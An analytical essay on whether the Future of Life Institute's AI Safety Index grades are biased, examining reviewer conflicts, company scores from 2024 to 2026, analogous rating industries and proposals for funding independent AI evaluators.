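No court seems to have ruled on Encode's objection. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for how it sought evidence in the Musk case, but by his own account the rebuke was about OpenAI's conduct more broadly. Kwon said that the groups had left most of OpenAI's questions unanswered and that the period for gathering evidence was over. In April 2026, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

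OpenAI has shown no evidence that Musk funded any of these groups' campaigns against it. Some groups withheld documents, however, so this doesn't prove that he didn't. FLI received a large gift from him in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

O'Leary's question was reasonable. According to public records, FLI board member Jaan Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, and FLI had given Encode a grant. Neither fact shows that Tallinn or FLI directed Encode's work, but they are closer to what O'Leary described than anything OpenAI has shown about Musk.

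The subpoenas also created a possible conflict of interest for two of the index's reviewers. Revanur, Encode's president, graded companies for FLI both before and after OpenAI subpoenaed her group. Dylan Hadfield-Menell publicly called Kwon's reasoning "ridiculous" in the autumn of 2025 and served on the panel whose grades came out that December. OpenAI could fairly have asked that neither of them grade it. But disqualifying anyone a company had subpoenaed would let companies remove reviewers they disliked, so it would be better for FLI to disclose the dispute and publish the grades with and without those two reviewers.

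OpenAI still answered FLI's survey in the spring of 2026, after subpoenaing FLI. It ranked second in both index editions that followed the subpoenas.

### A different suspect in 2026

In autumn 2026, critics of AI safety groups, including Bass in the dispute over METR, made a similar accusation but named Anthropic rather than Musk as the hidden interest.

It is hard to believe both that FLI was helping Musk and that it was secretly working for Anthropic. OpenAI suspected the first in 2025, but Musk's company xAI then got an F in FLI's 2026 index. FLI's leaders condemned Anthropic in November 2026, which would be odd if FLI was working for the company. FLI could in principle have served one interest in one year and another in the next. But people who make these accusations should say which grade they think the money changed, and so far they haven't.

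In September 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, criticized competitors rather than the graders, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic were using warnings about AI safety to cover up "negligence" in how they develop and release their systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If he is right, FLI's indicator for acknowledging extreme risks rewards companies for a public relations tactic, which would be a fault in the index even if everyone at FLI were sincere.

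### When does a grader's motive matter?

The objections so far concern FLI's method or someone's motives. None of the companies that replied to Reuters, Axios or AFP named a factual error in FLI's evidence. This is mild evidence that the facts are mostly right, since a company can correct a factual error without arguing about philosophy. But the companies may have sent corrections privately, and a spokesperson answering a reporter on publication day has probably not read a report of more than 100 pages.

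A grader's motives and funding matter very little when readers can check the evidence themselves. For example, FLI writes that Mistral has no published safety framework. Mistral could refute this with a link if it had one, and otherwise the statement is true even if FLI's staff dislike the company.

Motive matters more when someone has to judge how much a fact should count, as in the dispute over SB 53. Kwon says OpenAI didn't oppose the bill and only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. Calvin says OpenAI asked the governor to waive the requirements for any company that does evaluation work with the federal government. Anyone with a copy of OpenAI's letter can check what it asked for, but reviewers have to judge whether the request amounts to opposing the bill and how many marks OpenAI should lose for it under FLI's indicator on policy engagement. Two honest reviewers could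 read the same letter and give a B and a D. When the right answer is that uncertain, a reviewer's dislike of OpenAI could easily decide the grade without anyone noticing, including the reviewer.

A reader can check every item of evidence in FLI's grading sheets but can't easily tell what the staff left out. The companies know what they have done, so they can spot omissions. A complaint that FLI ignored a particular safety program would be more useful than a general statement of commitment.

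FLI says it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company filling in the survey wants a good grade, and readers know even less about how that affects its answers than about how FLI's opinions affect the grades.

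## Do the published grades show bias?

FLI has published 30 overall scores in four editions, enough to check some suspicions about its motives. Reviewers loyal to Musk would grade xAI generously and probably OpenAI harshly. If a stake in Anthropic influenced the grades, Anthropic would score well. Reviewers who were simply alarmed about AI would give every company low grades.

| Company | Dec. 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
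|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The 2025 scores come from two reports by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition*. Comparisons between editions are rough because FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, then raised it to 35 and later to 37, and the panel changed slightly each time.

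### Did xAI get an easy ride?

xAI came fifth of six, fourth of seven, fourth of eight and seventh of nine. OpenAI, which Musk was suing, rose from third place to second and stayed there. This is close to the opposite of what loyalty to Musk would produce.

One result does look suspicious. In the first edition, xAI had the highest score of any company in Transparency and Communication, at 2.23. The penalty for ignoring FLI's survey doesn't explain this, because Anthropic would still have scored only 1.93 without its 0.3-point deduction. If the domain had been left out, xAI would have averaged 0.45 and finished last instead of Meta, which would have averaged 0.80.

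The grading criteria are a better explanation than loyalty to Musk. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers to reward companies that supported safety regulation and warned the public about catastrophic risks. Musk had supported SB 1047 and had been warning about AI for years. xAI also scored exactly 0 in Risk Assessment in the same edition. No grade is worth less than 0, so every reviewer who graded xAI in that domain (at least four people) must have given it an F, even though a D would have helped Musk.

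xAI's worst fall came in Summer 2026, just after Musk's lawyers had hired Russell. It lost 0.52 points overall. Judging by the letter grades, about three quarters of the loss came from Governance and Accountability, where it went from a D to an F, and Information Sharing, where it went from a C to a D. FLI's survey feeds into both domains, and xAI had stopped answering it.

OpenAI got its highest score so far in the Winter 2025 edition, even though it had subpoenaed FLI and Encode before the grading. Its Current Harms grade fell from a B to a C-, but Cumming attributed the lower grades in that domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, and xAI's grade fell just as far. One or two of the eight reviewers could still have held a grudge and kept OpenAI from scoring higher.

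### What Anthropic's first place can't tell you

Anthropic has come first in all four editions, by 0.58, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.38 points. A panel that favoured Anthropic would produce this result, but so would a fair panel if Anthropic had the best safety practices.

The less likely a fair panel would be to rank Anthropic first, the more its first place should raise suspicion of bias. Suppose a fair panel would rank Anthropic first 70% of the time and a biased one 95% of the time. A reader who was 20% sure that the panel was biased should be about 25% sure after seeing Anthropic in first place. Four first places are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because many of the same people graded the same company each time.

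The domain grades are more informative than the rank. These are the grades for Summer 2026:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
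| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic would still rank first if FLI dropped any one domain, so no single domain explains its lead. It received the same letter grade as OpenAI in Existential Safety, where the grades probably depend most on what reviewers believe about the future. Its lead in Information Sharing rests partly on the easily checked fact that it is the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions given to its chatbot) and a description of how its models are meant to behave.

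Anthropic's largest lead over OpenAI, a full letter, is in Governance and Accountability, where grades have been unstable. In Summer 2025, Anthropic got an A- and OpenAI a C-. Six months later they got a B- and a C+, so the gap shrank from 2.0 points to 0.4. Anthropic's grade fell even though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in the later edition that the company had improved its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. Between the two editions, FLI moved lobbying from this domain to Information Sharing, two reviewers joined, and OpenAI changed its corporate structure. Nobody outside FLI can tell how much each change mattered, but it would be hard to explain the whole swing by the companies' actions alone.

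#### Similar conduct, different grades

Cases where several companies did similar things are a good place to look for favouritism.

By Summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind's grade for Safety Frameworks fell from a C+ to a C, and OpenAI's stayed at a C+. Anthropic's rose from a C+ to a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

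There are innocent explanations for this, although it looks bad. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and gave it credit for outside checks on its procedures and risk reports. Meta's grade also rose, from a D+ to a C-, even though Meta had backed away from its pause commitments too. And a score increase of as little as 0.01 points can move a company from a C+ to a B-.

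Reviewers may have treated Anthropic more harshly than its competitors over military work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral seek defence partnerships, yet FLI says reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. That link could justify a harsher judgment. Comments are also optional, so some reviewers may have marked other companies down without saying so.

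#### Do other raters agree?

Comparing FLI's grades with other ratings is only a limited check for bias. SaferAI also put Anthropic first, but FLI draws on SaferAI's evidence in one domain, so the two ratings are not fully independent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Google, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. It does not name Anthropic among them. FLI gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- in Information Sharing, which is compatible with Stanford's result because FLI has no indicator for a model's size or architecture.

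### Are the grades low because the reviewers are alarmed?

No company has ever scored above 2.67, which is consistent with alarmed reviewers grading harshly, but also with the industry being bad at safety.

The reviewers sometimes give high grades. Anthropic has received three A- grades, for governance and information sharing in Summer 2025 and for information sharing again that winter. Grades also haven't fallen steadily as AI has become more powerful. The average for the six companies in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.57 to 1.74, then fell to 1.63. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), Russell said that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Yet the top three companies' scores had barely moved since the winter.

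This makes it less likely that reviewers were just expressing their mood. They could still have been consistently too harsh, which would leave the trend and the ranking unchanged. Measuring that would require knowing the correct grades, or at least having a very different panel grade the same evidence.

A general fall in grades is hard to interpret. In Risk Assessment, six of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions got a lower grade in Summer 2026. Z.ai went from a D+ to an F, and Anthropic and OpenAI both went from a B to a C+. The companies' testing may have become worse or less well documented, or the reviewers may have started to expect more. Two reviewers had also left and one had joined, and the two who left may have been more lenient than the others.

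### The ranking without Existential Safety

Critics who think the danger of human extinction is exaggerated would probably remove the Existential Safety domain first. Converting the letter grades in the table above to numbers gives an estimate of the effect. Anthropic's other five grades (2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3) average 2.80, and including its D+ (1.3) for Existential Safety lowers the average to 2.55.

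| Company | Average of letters, all six domains | Average of letters, without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.14 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.26 |

The four stay in the same order, and their scores rise by 0.16 to 0.25 points. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows slightly, from 0.45 to 0.54.

These figures are all a little too low, because FLI appears to round domain grades down, as it does overall grades. In the first edition, a domain score of 2.67 became a C+. In Summer 2026, all nine companies' published scores are 0.06 to 0.31 points higher than the average of their letter grades.

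The published scores allow a better estimate. Anthropic's 2.66 is the average of six domain scores, so the six add up to about 15.96. Its D+ in Existential Safety means a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. Subtracting that score and dividing by five gives an average of 2.85 to 2.93 for the other five domains. The same method gives 2.40 to 2.48 for OpenAI, 2.15 to 2.21 for Google DeepMind and 1.44 to 1.58 for Meta.

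Without the domain, Anthropic would get a B- instead of a C+ and OpenAI a C+ instead of a C, while Google DeepMind and Meta would keep their grades. Anthropic would still come first, but FLI could no longer say that no company did better than a C+.

Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might change places if the Existential Safety domain were dropped. Z.ai would score between 0.92 and 1.06, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.90 and 1.04. These are ranges because both companies got an F in that domain, which covers any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Alibaba Cloud is ahead if you average the letter grades, with or without the domain. It is reasonable to treat the two companies as tied.

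### How much damage could one reviewer do?

Suppose five reviewers grade each domain. Four give a company a B- (2.7) and the fifth, who dislikes it, gives it a D (1.0). The company's average in that domain falls by 0.34 points, from 2.70 to 2.36. If this happens in only one domain, the overall score drops by about 0.06, which matters only for near-ties such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

If the same reviewer does it in all six domains, the overall score drops by the full 0.34. That is more than the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so one hostile reviewer could have dropped OpenAI from second place. The drop is less than the 0.38 points between Anthropic and OpenAI.

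The figure of five reviewers is an assumption. FLI said that at least four people graded each section in the first edition, but for Summer 2026 it says only that not all seven reviewers graded every domain. The answer depends quite heavily on the number:

| Reviewers per domain | Points lost overall | More than OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27)? | More than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38)? |
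|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.34 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.28 | Yes, just | No |
| 7 | 0.24 | No | No |

FLI assigns domains by expertise, which limits how far one biased reviewer can shift a company's score. With five reviewers per domain, a reviewer who graded only four of the six domains could lower it by about 0.23 points, not enough to move OpenAI below Google DeepMind. But a reviewer who marked OpenAI down and Google DeepMind up could reverse their order with smaller changes to each.

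### What the individual grades would reveal

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps each reviewer's grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment". FLI, or someone it trusts, could use those grades to run much better tests for bias.

The simplest test would be to recalculate the results seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time. In the example above, leaving out the hostile reviewer would raise the company's domain score from 2.36 back to 2.70. If Anthropic stayed first and OpenAI second in all seven versions, no single reviewer could be responsible for that order. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind swapped places when one reviewer was left out, second place would depend on that reviewer's judgment. That would be a reason to read that reviewer's justifications carefully, but it wouldn't prove bias, because he or she may have noticed something the others missed. The test also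 wouldn't detect any bias that all seven reviewers share.

Comparing the reviewers' severity would help to separate harshness from favouritism. You would work out how far each reviewer's grades were from those of colleagues who graded the same company in the same domain. Unless the domains matched, anyone who graded only Existential Safety would look harsh.

A reviewer might grade companies 0.7 points lower than the other reviewers do on average. If the gap is about 0.7 for all nine companies, the reviewer is strict, and statistical methods can correct for that. But the reviewer could also average 0.7 points lower by grading eight companies 0.5 points lower and OpenAI 2.3 points lower. That would be evidence of bias against OpenAI, especially if the reviewer had a dispute with the company. Small gaps unrelated to reviewers' ties would be evidence against favouritism.

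Some odd results would turn up by chance. Seven reviewers and nine companies make 63 pairs. If you flagged every pair with a gap at least as large as chance produces one time in 20, you would expect about three false alarms. It would be fairer to choose the pairs to check in advance, and the obvious choices would be Russell's grades for OpenAI and xAI and Revanur's for OpenAI.

The individual grades could also help explain the fall in Risk Assessment. Six reviewers served on both the last two panels. If those who graded the domain both times gave similar grades in each edition, the change of panel probably caused the fall. If their grades fell too, either the evidence got worse or they became stricter.

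The published comments hint that reviewers differ in severity. For Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A reviewer who treats missing information as failure will give lower grades than one who does not, and the difference will mostly affect companies that disclose little.

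For a third test, FLI could remove the company names from the evidence, have some reviewers grade the anonymous version, and compare the results with the existing grades for the named version. If Anthropic's lead shrank, its name had probably been helping it, but if the lead stayed the same, reviewers were probably responding to the evidence.

Concealing a company's identity would work for a whistleblowing policy or a description of how the company tests its models. It would be nearly impossible for lobbying or corporate structure, because any expert would recognize Anthropic's trust or Musk's public statements within a few lines. It also wouldn't correct for any indicators that happen to suit Anthropic.

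## Do funding and viewpoint change ratings in other fields, and which payment rules help?

Older rating industries allow better tests for bias than FLI's published grades. For example, researchers have followed a bond rater that changed who paid it, and have remeasured factory smoke to check whether an auditor lied. Most of this research is on raters who take money from the companies they rate, which FLI refuses to do. Studies of raters who share owners with the companies they rate, or who have political sympathies, are closer to FLI's situation.

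### When the company pays

Medicine has the most evidence. Since the mid-1990s, hundreds of studies have compared industry-funded drug trials with those funded by other sources. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers often treat the funding like a drug and look for its effect on the health of medical research.

The standard review of industry funding in medical research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues wrote for Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies. It covers 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials. Trials with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent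 trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would be expected to find the same. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the 2012 edition drew on 48 papers and had a ratio of 1.32, so the estimate hardly changed as the evidence grew.

Heres, Davis, Maino and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the sponsored ones. They titled their paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and these results can't all be right. Companies may simply pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, but that can't explain the contradiction.

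The sponsored trials in the Cochrane review did as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks miss whatever causes the difference. A company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. She traced much of the sponsorship effect to unpublished results, and found that the effect shrank once researchers had to register trials in advance.

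Industry funding is also linked to favourable results in nutrition research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19. If those seven results had been distributed at random among the 35 studies, the chance of none being in the industry-funded group would have been less than 1%. The evidence from surgery is less clear. Of 11 studies, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six didn't, though most of them didn't search for trials systematically.

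These ratios don't apply to FLI's grades, because no AI company pays FLI, but the way the bias arose may still be relevant. It often came from the choice of what to compare, before anyone had collected data, and FLI's staff make a similar choice when they pick the indicators. Checking the facts in the grading sheets would not show whether including an indicator on FLI's own petition biases the grades.

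#### A bond rater changes who pays

Drug companies choose which trials to fund, so sponsored and independent trials differ in many ways. Bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, provide a cleaner comparison because two agencies often rate the same bond. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until mid-1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

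| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | About the same |

S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's in 1974, whereas an improving economy should have raised both. The relative rise occurred only on bonds that promised S&P higher fees or whose weaker credit gave issuers more need of a favour. That makes it much harder to attribute the rise to an unrelated change in S&P's methods.

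A payment rule that raises ratings doesn't necessarily make them worse. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Samuel Bonsall (2014) studied the same switches to issuer-pay and found that ratings also became more informative about companies' prospects, perhaps because issuers told the agencies more. METR makes a similar exchange when it accepts companies' terms in return for access to their internal models.

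A second rater with a different source of funding can help. Han Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company followed its credit risk more closely after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating it too. This is a decent argument for having both evaluators paid by companies and indexes paid for by donors, as long as they don't copy each other's evidence.

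### Shared owners and other business

Jaan Tallinn sits on FLI's board and led an early investment in Anthropic. The nearest parallel is a rating company whose shareholders also own shares in the firms it rates.

In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (2021), Tang, Yan and Yao tested whether shared ownership affects environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as pollution and treatment of workers. They found that "sister firms", which have shareholders in common with the rater, got higher ratings than other firms. This difference alone doesn't prove bias, because a large investor may like well-run companies and buy shares in them as well as in the rater.

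In *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017) compared Moody's ratings with S&P's to test whether Moody's favoured firms linked to its own shareholders. After Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, its two big long-term shareholders were Berkshire Hathaway and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors. Moody's rated firms in which these shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. If the firms had merely been better run, S&P should have rated them more favourably too.

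These results make it reasonable to worry about Tallinn's influence, and suggest that any bias would favour Anthropic. But they come from commercial companies, whose managers work for shareholders. FLI has no shareholders, Tallinn is one of five directors, and outsiders assign the grades, so any effect on FLI's index is probably smaller.

Since 2013, the European Union has barred credit rating agencies from rating a company if someone owns at least 10% of both the agency and the company, and has required agencies to disclose the tie if someone owns at least 5% of both. A similar rule for AI indexes would need to cover directors and donors, since nonprofits have no owners. It might still not cover Tallinn, because a stake well below 5% can be worth a lot of money at Anthropic's current valuation. A threshold in dollars would suit AI companies better.

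Bak-Coleman illustrates the broader problem with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group that the father's charity funds. Evaluators applying a rule about his own shares would find no conflict of interest, even though his father's money has funded both organizations.

#### Selling something else to the company you rate

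A rater can also have a conflict of interest when its parent company sells other services to the companies it rates. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied what happened after Moody's and S&P bought two ESG raters. Companies that were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings started to get higher ESG ratings than companies that weren't, even though the ESG raters had gained no new customers of their own.

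Under the EU's regulation of ESG ratings, which has applied since July 2026, a company that sells ESG ratings needs authorization from the EU's markets regulator and can't also sell consulting, credit ratings or audits. It can run certain other businesses if it keeps them separate from its ratings work and manages the conflicts of interest. The ban applies to a legal entity, not a whole corporate group, so Moody's can still own an ESG rater as a separate subsidiary. That separation may not prevent the problem Li, Lou and Zhang found, since it came from the raters' parent company.

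Lawmakers wrote the regulation for a commercial market, not for AI safety indexes. If a similar rule covered them, FLI would have little to change, but SaferAI would have to choose between helping G42 write its safety framework and scoring it.

### Raters with political friends

FLI's critics worry more about beliefs than about owners, and the best comparison for that concern is Freedom House, an American nonprofit that has scored countries on political freedom since the 1970s. People have long suspected it of favoring American allies. Nils Steiner (2016) tested this in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* by checking whether the gap between a country's Freedom House score and its score on other democracy indexes depended on the country's ties to the United States. Before 1988 it did, with Freedom House rating allies as more democratic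 than the other indexes did. The evidence for later years is weaker and less consistent.

At about that time, the Cold War ended and a team took over the ratings, which Raymond Gastil had mostly produced himself. Either change could explain the improvement. Funding probably doesn't, because the American government seems to have become Freedom House's main funder only later. If so, the bias came mostly from views the raters already held, and rules about funding would not have caught it. Steiner's method measures only how raters differ, so it can't rule out that the other indexes were too hard on American allies.

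You could run the same test on FLI by checking whether it gives higher scores than other raters do to companies that agree with it. But Steiner had several decades of scores for well over a hundred countries, and FLI rates only nine companies. Z.ai is the only one whose chief executive signed FLI's petition, so the test would depend on a single company.

Political scientists have also argued over whether pessimistic experts score too severely, much like the dispute over alarmed AI reviewers. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) pointed out that experts' scores show democracy declining around the world, while countable facts, such as how often governments lose elections, show little change. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Knutsen and colleagues (2024), who work on V-Dem, a large democracy dataset, replied that tests on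 their own experts' scores found little sign of this. They could run those tests because V-Dem keeps and releases each expert's scores without names. FLI could release its reviewers' grades in the same way.

### One good impression

Raters can also disagree when neither money nor politics is involved. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters. Correlations between pairs of raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate above 0.9.

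The three economists sorted 709 indicators into common categories and worked out where the disagreement came from:

- 56% came from measurement, where raters assess the same thing in different ways, for example by judging labour practices from staff turnover or from lawsuits;
- 38% came from scope, where one rater includes a subject such as lobbying and another leaves it out;
- 6% came from the weights they give each subject.

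Critics of FLI focus mostly on scope, particularly Existential Safety. If AI indexes are like ESG ratings, critics should give at least as much attention to how reviewers measure the things everyone agrees to include.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". After they adjusted for how good a company looked to all the raters, a rater that scored it well in one category still tended to score it well in the others. This resembles the halo error in staff appraisals. They suggest it may arise because rating firms often have one analyst cover a whole company, so the analyst's good impression of the company affects its score in every category.

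This finding applies to AI better than most, because the bias can arise without payment or a conflict of interest. An FLI reviewer who admires Anthropic's research may judge its whistleblowing policy more favorably. FLI could prevent some of this by having each reviewer grade only one domain, but four reviewers for each of the six domains would require 24 people instead of seven.

More information from companies won't necessarily make raters agree. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The raters had more facts to consider but no agreed way of interpreting them.

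### How Gujarat fixed its pollution audits

The studies so far show that incentives and outlook can affect ratings, but not how to fix the problem. The best evidence on how to fix it comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required many factories to have a yearly audit of their pollution. The factory picked the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the other half, four things changed:

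1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't look for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit and didn't depend on the result.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

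Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The technicians' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if people were making them up.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

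The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The plants presumably cut emissions because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors part of its regular audit system in 2015.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Pooled payment without the second measurement might have had a much smaller effect, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still save effort by inventing a number.

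### Anthropic pays Accenture

The old Gujarat system closely resembles an arrangement Anthropic announced on September 18, 2026. Accenture, a large consulting firm, will place evaluators inside Anthropic to assess its models' alignment, test their safeguards and try to make them misbehave. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

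Anthropic will fund the work directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet. The admission is unusually frank, although Anthropic could have started a pool with its own billion dollars and invited its competitors to join.

The fee may not be the main problem. Accenture's yearly revenue is about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that revenue, far below the 10% or 15% at which other professions start to worry about dependence on one client.

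Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more worrying. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a new service the two would sell together. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A finding that Claude is unsafe would therefore hurt a product Accenture recommends to its clients. Li, Lou and Zhang found higher ratings in a similar situation, where ratings could affect the sales of the rater's parent company rather than the rater's own.

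On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluators who work inside an AI company should have no "other significant commercial business" with it, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture fails the first condition. The signatories include Russell and Trager from FLI's 2026 panel, and Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI.

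Anthropic's October criteria rule out equity and financial or operational dependence. They also require expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. The post that contains them names three evaluators: Accenture, METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Accenture probably meets the financial criterion because it is so big. Whether it meets the operational one depends on how easily its developers could switch to another company's models. The criteria are narrower than the open letter's because a firm can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

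Payment rules don't affect Anthropic's right to redact METR's findings. Redactions must fit predefined categories, but Anthropic decides which material belongs in them (Mercer, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

### A pool for AI evaluation

Several groups have proposed something closer to the new Gujarat system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) has the most detailed proposal, a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, roughly the job that technicians do in Gujarat.

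| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central pool | Independent technicians |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Nobody announced |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry fees | The clearinghouse, through accreditation |
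| FLI's index | FLI | FLI | Nobody |

One weakness of the clearinghouse is that its fees would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor could stop paying and leave. Plant owners in Gujarat couldn't opt out, because audits were mandatory. A voluntary pool might still work if customers, insurers or governments required an audit before doing business with a company, but joining would then be effectively compulsory.

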